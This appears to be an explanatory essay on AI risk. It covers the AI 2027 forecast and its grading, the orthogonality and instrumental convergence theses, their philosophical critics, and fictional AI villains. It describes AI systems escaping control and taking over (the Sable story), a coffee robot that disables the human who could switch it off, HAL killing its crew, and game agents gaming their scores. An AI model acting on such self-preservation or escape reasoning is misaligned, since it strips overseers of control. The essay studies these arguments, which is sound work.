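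Lifland also described a problem with writing down whatever is most likely at each step. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, the best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary will. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶), so a story made entirely of best guesses would probably be too dull. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have had too few strange events. But critics can easily mock any particular strange event in a story, because that exact event probably won't happen.

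Because the story gives dates and numbers, its predictions can be checked against real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a well-known programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5% rather than 85%. The paper judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. One exception was OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the story, while the real gap between the top American companies looked more like zero to two months.

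In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. They had also removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores from mid-2025, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They considered the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, and saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects as the story describes.

The authors graded their own forecasts, and some of the grades depend on which version of the forecast they compare with reality. One example is METR's measure of the longest programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. By February, progress on this measure had been 1.04 times as fast as a central version of their model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

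Describing the pace as 75% also assumes that the world is following the story's path and differs only in speed. Nearly everything the authors have been able to measure so far concerns money, computing power and technical skill. Those figures could look much the same whether or not AI systems later deceive their makers. The grades are therefore decent evidence that the authors understand the industry, but much weaker evidence that the story's ending will come true.

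### What detail costs and what it is good for

Stating a probability for a detail helps readers judge how much to trust it, but it doesn't make the details any more likely to occur together. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%. If that chance doesn't depend on the AI's particular goal, and the goal has a 20% chance, the higher of his two figures, then the chance of both is less than 10%, even if everything earlier in the story is certain, including the theft and the committee's decision. Kokotajlo made a similar point on a Lawfare podcast, calling *AI 2027* one of many possible futures and the one that seemed most likely to its authors.

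Readers may not remember that. Lifland says some people focused on the exact year or were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median estimate. The title probably contributed to both reactions. Kokotajlo's own median for AI that could match human experts at almost everything was already 2028 when the story came out.

The authors also wanted the story to grip people. Lifland says a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument, and that Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo insists the events themselves remained the authors' best guess. But if absorbed readers notice fewer false notes, as Green and Brock found, then the rewriting that attracted so many people may also have made them less critical. Someone using the scenario to form beliefs would do well to read the separate, drier forecasts too.

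Detail is more useful for planning, because a plan can fail at a step that a summary leaves out. While writing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project tried to invent a good ending in which humanity had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but it couldn't find a version of international politics that made this seem realistic. Such a version may still exist, but the attempt showed the group which part of the problem it had to work on. In July 2026, it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it currently knows of.

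A scenario can help in this way even if it is unlikely. Planners of a fire drill have to choose where the imagined fire starts, and people learn where the exits are even though a real fire will probably start elsewhere. People would learn less if the imagined fire were always in the kitchen, so planners need several scenarios that differ in important ways.

Yudkowsky has used a story himself, despite his essay against treating fiction as evidence. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Part of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads a virus that causes cancer, which makes people depend on the AI for treatment. Humanity eventually dies out.

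They tell readers not to take Sable's route as a prediction. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger player, where you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's essay as long as the argument that we would lose doesn't rest on the story. Sable's story is a fair answer to someone who can't see how a program without a body could hurt anyone, because one plausible route is enough. The claim in the book's title covers every route, so no number of such stories could establish it. It depends on an argument about what such an AI would want and how capable it would be.

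## What is the case that intelligence and goals are independent?

Arguments about what a superhuman AI would want usually start from the orthogonality thesis. The thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If intelligence is one axis and final goals are the other, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent.

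Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, not wisdom or kindness. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, would have preferred the word "efficiency". Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, also gives a rough test, by which a machine has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. A machine that ends up making ice cream wherever it begins has ice cream among its goals, whether or not it feels any desire for it.

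In nine studies reported in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), the 3,895 participants tended to infer that a more intelligent machine was also more moral. In two of the pilot studies, people rated an AI, then read about a breakthrough that made it much more intelligent or much more moral. Those who read about the gain in intelligence then rated the AI as more moral too, but also as more dangerous. The wording may explain some of the results, because at least one pilot study illustrated the machine's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research, which makes a machine sound well-meaning as well as clever.

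### What the thesis leaves open

Bostrom's claim is about what is logically possible, not what is likely. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine whatever goal its makers choose may not be easy in practice. Someone can accept that a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its only goal and still think that nobody will build one, or that current training methods would produce something much more like us.

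*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, then use it as a claim about what is likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. That criticism is fair to make of anyone who does this, but Armstrong doesn't. He thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

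Armstrong considers the thesis false if taken literally. A highly intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check, would cripple any machine that had it. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that isn't absurdly complex and doesn't refer to their own intelligence.

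*Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page that Yudkowsky edits with others, describes a stronger version, which is closer to a claim about engineering. It holds that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Bostrom also goes beyond possibility when he writes that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That seems plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, since pi is much easier to define than human welfare. It is less obvious for a language model, whose developers start by training it on human writing.

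### Believing something without caring about it

One argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Suppose two people believe that a bridge is about to collapse. One wants to save lives and stops the traffic, while the other wants dramatic footage and sets up a camera. Telling them the exact minute of the collapse would help both of them. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including what people consider wrong, without acquiring any desire to act on that knowledge.

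Hume's view is contested, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, any one of three possibilities would be enough for a machine's intelligence and goals to be independent. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, it might be extremely intelligent and never form them, or its makers might build it so differently from us that it has nothing quite like beliefs and desires.

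Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from good sense. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning. He might, for example, book all his dental work for Tuesdays months in advance.

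### Swapping a planner's goal

A program that plans routes is a simple example of how a goal can change while intelligence stays the same. Such a program might find a route from home to the office on a small map. By road, home is 2 km from the bridge and 4 km from the mill, and the bridge and the mill are 1 km apart. The office is 7 km from the bridge and 3 km from the mill. The program lists every route that visits no place twice, adds up the distances for each, and picks the route with the lowest total.

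| Route | Distance |
|---|---|
| Home, bridge, mill, office | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 km |
| Home, mill, office | 4 + 3 = 7 km |
| Home, bridge, office | 2 + 7 = 9 km |
| Home, mill, bridge, office | 4 + 1 + 7 = 12 km |

It picks the 6 km route. If a programmer changes "lowest" to "highest", it picks the 12 km route. The map, the list and the arithmetic are the same, so neither version is more intelligent than the other. On a larger map, a faster processor would help both the version that saves petrol and the one that wastes it. Better information about the roads would never make the second version choose short routes, because it scores them as worse.

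The swap isn't always this easy. A program can't list every route on a map of a whole country. Fast methods for finding the shortest route rely on the fact that adding a road never makes a route shorter, so they can discard routes that are already too long. This doesn't work for the longest route, and computer scientists know of no fast method that always finds it. That is consistent with the strong version of the thesis, which excludes the difficulty of the goal itself.

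A more serious limit is that this program stores its goal in a single replaceable instruction. Nobody can reverse the goal of a large neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, by changing "lowest" to "highest".

### Armstrong's case for less tidy machines

Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true for any AI that works like the route planner, because its makers can replace one goal with another. Most of his paper is about machines that work differently, such as neural networks and digital copies of human minds.

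Armstrong begins with how much people vary, from saints and serial killers to firefighters and conceptual artists. He argues that if we could build an AI as capable as a person, we could presumably build one with the goals of any person who has ever lived. He then extends the range with a thought experiment. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything the gunman demands, though his intelligence hasn't changed. A machine could contain both roles, with one part checking progress towards a strange goal and another doing the clever work to avoid punishment.

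The man still wants only to stay alive, so the example works only if we treat him and the gunman as one agent. That is reasonable for a machine that contains both parts, because outsiders would have to deal with what the whole machine does.

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis for superhuman machines must believe there is some goal that no highly capable machine could have. If so, a human society desperate to build a highly capable machine with that goal would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. It would fail even if its engineers knew that their machines tended to drift towards other goals and did everything they could to prevent it. The society needn't share the goal, because a credible threat from a more powerful being would be motive enough.

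His other main argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. Suppose we connect one to a machine of merely human ability that has an unpleasant goal. The weaker machine asks which of its options would best achieve the goal, then carries out that option. Together they act as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that anyone could build such an oracle.

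Someone who thinks that every superintelligence becomes moral might well expect the oracle to refuse to answer questions about mass murder. Armstrong responds that any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions anyway. It would be strange if it could do this for some goals but not for others. This argument makes the thesis more plausible but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove it for machines that people could build.

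### Why a machine with a harmless goal might be dangerous

A machine that cares only about the digits of pi might calculate them without harming anyone, so Bostrom needs a separate premise to argue that it would be dangerous. He calls this premise instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine can't calculate pi if someone has switched it off, and it can calculate more digits with more computers.

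Even a modest goal can lead to this. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded. If checking has no downside and the machine has no better use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are independent theses. If every superintelligence turned out to be kind, it would still find money and computers useful, so instrumental convergence could be true and orthogonality false. If machines could have any goal but nearly all goals needed few resources, orthogonality would be true and instrumental convergence false. Bostrom uses orthogonality to argue that we can't assume a superintelligence would care about us, and instrumental convergence to argue that we can't assume an indifferent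 one would leave us alone.

These tendencies have exceptions. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, and Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its own brain. A machine with equally powerful rivals may have little to gain by expanding. His most dramatic prediction, that a machine would spread through space collecting resources without limit, applies to one with cheap technology and no serious opponents.

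In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that instrumental convergence is too weak to imply that AI would destroy humanity. The thesis doesn't specify how much power an agent would seek, or how it would weigh power against its other values. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Predicting destruction would require showing that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seizing power in ways that harm humanity was the machine's best option overall. Svarc suggests that very capable machines might have many goals, perhaps including deference to people or a preference for avoiding violence.

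That is a good objection to the claim that catastrophe follows logically from the two theses. It is less reassuring about a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, because the machine has no other goal to weigh against calculating more. The danger from a real system would therefore depend partly on whether its goals are narrow or varied, and orthogonality permits both.

### What the paperclips are for

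The paperclip maximiser, the most famous illustration of these ideas, is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. It does this to people because they are made of usable material and might try to switch it off, not because it hates them.

The paperclip example combines a trivial goal, which orthogonality allows, with a drive to acquire resources, which instrumental convergence predicts. Describing such a mind doesn't prove that it is possible, but the example is useful because it exposes the assumption that intelligence brings good judgement about goals. Readers make this assumption when they feel that something so intelligent would surely notice how pointless paperclips are.

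Yudkowsky offers a less outlandish version. If an alien credibly promised us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. So planning how to make paperclips takes no unusual kind of thought. But we would be making them for the money, so the example doesn't show that an agent could value paperclips for their own sake.

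*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios like the paperclip maximiser "highly unrealistic" because they completely separate intelligence from values. This could be a valid criticism of a forecast, but paperclips are only one of several arbitrary examples in Bostrom's paper, and the argument would be the same with sand grains or with no example at all.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at reasoning about means and ends, argues that this skill can serve almost any end, and argues that some means are useful for most ends. None of these premises depends on fiction. Science fiction appears in his paper only as a warning against assuming that other minds share human motives. He quotes Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found her attractive and apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would.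 Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be even less human than an alien's, since the alien would at least have evolved.

### Would a wiser machine see that it was wrong?

Some philosophers would expect the paperclip maximiser to give up its goal. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A machine far better than us at discovering truths should discover these too, and might then realise that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people.

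The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that this requires that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that an agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out.

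Parts of it are popular among specialists. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, roughly the view that sincerely judging an act to be right motivates a person to do it. From these figures alone, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung expects realists to be less inclined towards internalism than other people, which would make the overlap smaller than if the two views were unrelated.

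He also argues that internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true. Suppose a professor writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but is cruel without hesitation. A strict internalist will say that he doesn't sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong and is only using the words. The internalist would have to say the same about a machine that declares killing wrong while it turns people into paperclips, but this would only change how we describe the machine, not stop it.

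A moral realist could answer that a machine unable to make sincere moral judgements has missed some important truths, so it isn't fully intelligent. Even by that definition, such a machine could still plan better than any human. Bostrom focused on planning ability because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do.

A machine that followed the true morality might not be safe for us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if only the total amount of pleasure mattered morally, a perfectly moral machine would have reason to turn all matter, including our brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

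Because Häggström is uncertain about the Tall Order, he lowers his estimate of the risk but doesn't dismiss it. If there were a 20% chance that the Tall Order was true and would keep us safe, a 10% risk of catastrophe would fall to 8%.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They summarise the case for existential risk as two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. The same mistake occurs with "light" in the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.

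Müller and Cannon argue that warnings about superintelligence escaping our control refer to general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds. Humans can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and change them. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about instrumental intelligence, which only serves the goals an agent already has. A game-playing program can be superhuman in this narrower sense without threatening anyone, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

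Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why its thinking would stop there. Those who warn about AI suppose that the program could think of killing all humans to improve its chances, yet never think that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". The line between these two thoughts seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

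Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts. A very intelligent agent can consider a claim without accepting it, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and conclude that it isn't. If the machine measures importance only by games won, it can ask whether anything matters more than winning and, by that measure, correctly answer no. Its present goal is the only standard it has for judging other goals. Giving up Go would usually mean winning fewer games, so it has a reason to keep its goal.

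There are exceptions, and Häggström gives a strange one. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser switches its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the more powerful AI will make and preserve a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser accepts because that way there will be more paperclips.

This reply shows that a machine can think broadly about means without revising its ends. But it assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so was never really a paperclip maximiser. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible.

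It isn't clear that people have goals like that. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting that they will love the child for its own sake. If training produced an AI with goals as unsettled as ours, it might revise them as we do. So Müller and Cannon have a good reason to doubt that every superintelligence would resemble the paperclip maximiser, but not to doubt that one could. They also accept that very capable instrumental AI could do significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

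### What trained systems add

Current AI systems provide some evidence that ability and goals are only loosely connected in practice. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a score. Engineers can use the same method to train systems for almost any score. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. They became very good at raising the score, but this skill did not lead them to pursue what the designers wanted.

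But a video game is a narrow setting. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with such a wide variety of scores. If only a few kinds of training produce broad ability, they may also limit which goals the system can have. He also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a brilliant but amoral machine would be unlikely, though still possible.

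*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar case from biology. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. But those values needn't be kind. A cuckoo chick is also acting on evolved values when it pushes the other eggs out of the nest.

Language models didn't evolve, but they learn from text written by people who did, and they could pick up human values, good and bad, along with human knowledge. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a machine copied from a human brain might similarly inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. The thesis rules out very little about language models, so predictions about their behaviour have to come from studying how developers train them.

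Language models don't yet look much like single-minded maximisers. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from unreliable measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. The researchers concluded that most models weren't fully goal-directed. Newer models may be more so, and the study didn't measure which values the models had.

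Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that the more capable models on the market agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mostly to safety training, and say that capable models without it don't behave the same way. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), however, argues that sycophancy and unsafe use of software tools are still concerns after several generations of more capable models.

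Neither observation tests the thesis, because companies have been making models more capable and working on their behaviour at the same time. Researchers could test it by training models of several ability levels towards different values, including some models with no safety training, and checking whether the more capable ones drifted towards the same values. If they did, there would be more reason to hope that intelligence brings good values by default. Even then, the orthogonality thesis would still hold if a single highly capable model kept a harmful goal.

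## What do villains and heroes lead people to expect about a machine's goals?

If almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, you can infer very little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. A screenwriter has to give the machine a goal that the audience will understand quickly, and the easiest choice is a motive people already know from their own lives. Writers usually do this by relying on one of four assumptions.

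### Four assumptions that plots depend on

In *The Terminator*, Skynet becomes self-aware and immediately wants to survive. The plot depends on this because military equipment has to become an enemy without anyone choosing to make it one. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, so strictly it doesn't cover self-awareness. But if becoming self-aware means becoming much more intelligent, then under the thesis Skynet could acquire human desires, or it could go on caring only about intercepting missiles.

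*R.U.R.* assumes that a mistreated machine will resent its makers, because a workers' revolt needs a grievance that the audience can share. Again, the thesis implies only that resentment isn't inevitable. Engineers might build a machine that resents bad treatment, perhaps by copying a human brain, but they might also build an equally intelligent one that doesn't mind. Čapek's plot allows for this, because his robots work without complaint until a scientist makes some of them more like people.

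A third assumption is that a dangerous machine must be malicious. In *The Matrix*, a program called Agent Smith interrogates the rebel leader Morpheus and tells him how much humanity disgusts him. The machines already have a practical reason to keep people in pods, since they need the power, but the heroes need an opponent to fight. Orthogonality contradicts this assumption because it allows for a brilliant machine whose only goal is to cover the Earth's surface with solar panels. That would starve everyone, even if the machine felt no malice. Instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for very different goals, implies that machines with harmless-sounding goals could be dangerous too.

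The *Culture* novels can leave readers with the idea that a wiser machine must be kinder. The Minds could take whatever they liked from the humans, so the Culture is pleasant to live in only because the Minds are benevolent. The story needs only Banks's own Minds to be kind, which the orthogonality thesis allows. But the thesis contradicts the general rule if "wiser" means better at prediction and planning. If wisdom includes caring about the right things, the rule is more or less true by definition, but then it gives no reason to expect a better planner to be wise.

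| Assumption | Work | Why the plot needs it | If orthogonality is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that wakes up acquires human desires | *The Terminator* | Equipment has to become an enemy | It might, but it needn't |
| A mistreated machine resents its makers | *R.U.R.* | The rebels need a grievance | It might, but it needn't |
| A dangerous machine must be malicious | *The Matrix* | The heroes need an opponent | False, because a goal can be destructive without hatred |
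| A wiser machine must be kinder | The *Culture* novels | Rule by machines has to be pleasant | False, if "wiser" means better at planning |

### The monster on the magazine cover

The old magazine covers that Bostrom borrowed from Yudkowsky, which show insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, help explain how people come to attribute human motives to non-human minds. Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter on the risks of AI, doubts that the artists reasoned that all minds are alike. In his essay *Mind Projection Fallacy*, he suggests that our brains treat a woman's attractiveness as a property of her, like her height, so it seems obvious that the monster would notice it too. The title is the physicist E.T. Jaynes's name for the error of treating something in your own mind as a feature of the outside world.

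Pointing out the mistake may not be enough to correct it. Yudkowsky imagines telling an illustrator that a male insect would surely prefer female insects. The illustrator answers that the aliens will soon discover how soft human skin is, and will use their advanced technology to make themselves like it. They might be able to do this, but an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to change its taste. People reason similarly when they say that a superintelligent machine would realise that freedom is better than service. This realisation would change the machine's behaviour only if it already cared about freedom.

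The covers are weak evidence of projection, because the artists may have been thinking about their customers. Readers worry more about a kidnapped woman than a kidnapped cow, and a torn dress helps sell magazines. Similarly, a screenwriter can give a machine a human motive without believing real machines would have it, but the audience may still come to expect it.

A 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, which Yudkowsky describes, is better evidence that people picture other minds as human without meaning to. The participants firmly believed that God could be in several places and pay attention to several things at once. But when they read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, and then retold them or answered questions about them, they described God as in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer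 with sensors covering the whole Earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment was about attention and location, so it supports the claim about desires only indirectly.

People can usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, and Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation. If a complex trait needed ten genes, and half the population had each of them independently, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have all ten, so the trait would hardly ever work. Complex traits can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone shares the genes for them, which is why people in every known culture feel anger, fear and joy. Nothing similar requires a machine to have these emotions. Yudkowsky thinks two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

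We can't predict which minds engineers will build just from knowing that many kinds are possible. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* points out that agents built from language models have more human properties than older concepts of AI did. A model that has learned from human writing might react to an insult much as a person would. It is therefore more reasonable to expect such a model to resent mistreatment, because of its training rather than its intelligence.

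### Hatred where indifference would do

Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily imagine a machine that is both brilliant and deadly. This helps her understand the orthogonality thesis, because she no longer feels that anything so clever must be good. But she may also conclude that the danger is machines hating people, when the argument about AI risk only requires them to be indifferent. Data and the Minds have the opposite effect, because they are likable and suggest that goodness comes with intelligence.

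The Paris Review names Pinocchio and the Golem, a clay figure from Jewish legend, as the two main stories people tell about AI. Data, the android in Star Trek, is Pinocchio, and the Terminator is the Golem. Both machines' goals center on people, since Data longs to be human and the Terminator wants to kill someone. Neither story fits a machine that cares about something else entirely and notices people only when they are useful or in the way.

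*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against picturing dangerous AI as either a humanlike mind that hates us or a machine that misunderstands its instructions. It predicts an AI with strange goals that nobody asked for, which kills people as a side effect of pursuing those goals or as a step towards them. Orthogonality, the idea that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, doesn't by itself show that this forecast is likely to come true.

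Whether a machine is hostile or indifferent affects what might protect people from it. If resentment were the danger, treating machines well should help, and a friendly manner would be some reassurance. Kindness wouldn't change an indifferent machine's goals. But unlike Skynet, an indifferent machine has no reason to hunt down people who aren't in its way, and it might leave them alone if harming them would hinder its goals more than help.

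A machine can cause harm without malice. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s, recalls a 1981 accident at a Japanese factory, where a malfunctioning robotic arm pushed a repairman against another machine, which crushed him. Dennett asks why a Philadelphia newspaper reported this death when machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answers that people imagine a robot might have a mind and evil intentions.

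### HAL is harder to classify

An essay in Reactor, a science fiction magazine, argues that HAL isn't evil. On this reading, HAL kills the crew because its secret orders conflict with its duty to be truthful, and both are easier to follow when there is nobody left to lie to. Clarke's novel describes HAL as acting "Without rancor—but without pity".

But Clarke also gives HAL something like a nervous breakdown. In a passage Dennett quotes, the novel compares HAL to a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms, and in the film HAL says it is afraid. The Take reports that some viewers see signs of strain before the killing starts, because HAL wrongly diagnoses a hardware fault just after asking an astronaut about the mission's secrecy. If the lying distresses HAL, its motives are fairly human. The same conflicting instructions could explain either a cold calculation or a breakdown, and nobody can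 inspect HAL's program to find out which.

HAL also shows why "malicious" needs a careful definition. Dennett explains that the law requires a murderer to have a guilty mind, which can consist of purposes and beliefs without any emotion. Mr Spock from *Star Trek* could have one despite his famous lack of feeling. HAL kills the astronauts on purpose, whether or not it feels anything about them. An indifferent machine could also plan someone's death in detail, rather than only cause deaths by accident.

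### An imaginary mind may be impossible

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so a single real machine with superhuman intelligence and a terrible goal would strongly support it. A fictional machine doesn't support it, because the writer doesn't have to make the machine work. A novelist can write about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, even though Euclid proved that there isn't one, and readers can easily follow the story without seeing the number.

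*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* makes this objection with a different example. We can imagine a being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it refuses to believe in. But we would expect a real AI with great general intelligence to work out that evolution is true. Similarly, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that a machine could become that intelligent without realising that some things matter more than paperclips.

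The comparison with evolution assumes that a machine could discover that paperclips are worthless, and that this discovery would change the machine's goals. Defenders of orthogonality dispute both assumptions. But they can agree that a vivid character proves nothing, because their case rests on arguments about goals and planning. The route planner whose programmer swaps "lowest" for "highest" is better evidence for their view than Skynet, because anyone can build it and watch it pursue either goal, though it is far less capable than a superintelligence.

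Fictional heroes aren't evidence against the thesis, partly because they are invented too. Even if the android Data were real, he wouldn't be a counterexample, since the thesis allows intelligent machines to be kind. An opponent has to show that an equally intelligent machine couldn't be cruel or indifferent, and examples of kind machines alone can't show that.

### Zador and LeCun's case against fearing the Terminator

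In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that people worry about a robot takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. They say it provides the means but not the goal, so it doesn't create a drive to dominate. Evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, but Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems needn't have one because they didn't evolve.

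Zador and LeCun think people link intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were violent primates who used intelligence to gain status. Other intelligent animals are different. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun therefore suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, similarly blames the fear of a "Robopocalypse" on confusing intelligence with a will to power.

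This is a good answer to *The Terminator*, and it comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis. But it doesn't rule out a machine that seeks power as a means to something else. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook discussion in which other researchers raised this objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

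Let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off first. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and with probability 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero. Russell stressed that the robot had "No hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct, only the goal of fetching coffee.

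Zador objected that killing people is risky, because other people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. In the same model, if the robot has a 1% chance of being switched off but a 5% chance of failing after it presses the button, it does better to leave the person alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have other options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's objection is a good reason not to expect murder, but his alternative would still leave people without control of the robot.

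LeCun first replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That argument works if the task has a clear end and the robot accepts that it has finished. Bostrom's machine doesn't accept this, and keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. LeCun also argued that only very foolish engineers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to change the goal later. People build cars with brakes, after all. If the safeguards failed, he thought a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

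Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong goals, such as social media software that maximised clicks. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped doing this several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the goal had been wrong, while LeCun saw it as a normal correction that any new technology needs. The example partly supports both of them. Facebook did choose a bad goal and was able to change it, but its software wasn't intelligent enough to resist the change.

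By this stage LeCun was arguing that engineers could prevent the bad consequences, and he no longer relied on the claim that machines would have no reason to protect themselves. He still thought that drives arising as a means to an end would be much weaker than built-in ones. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. This was fair in 2019, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

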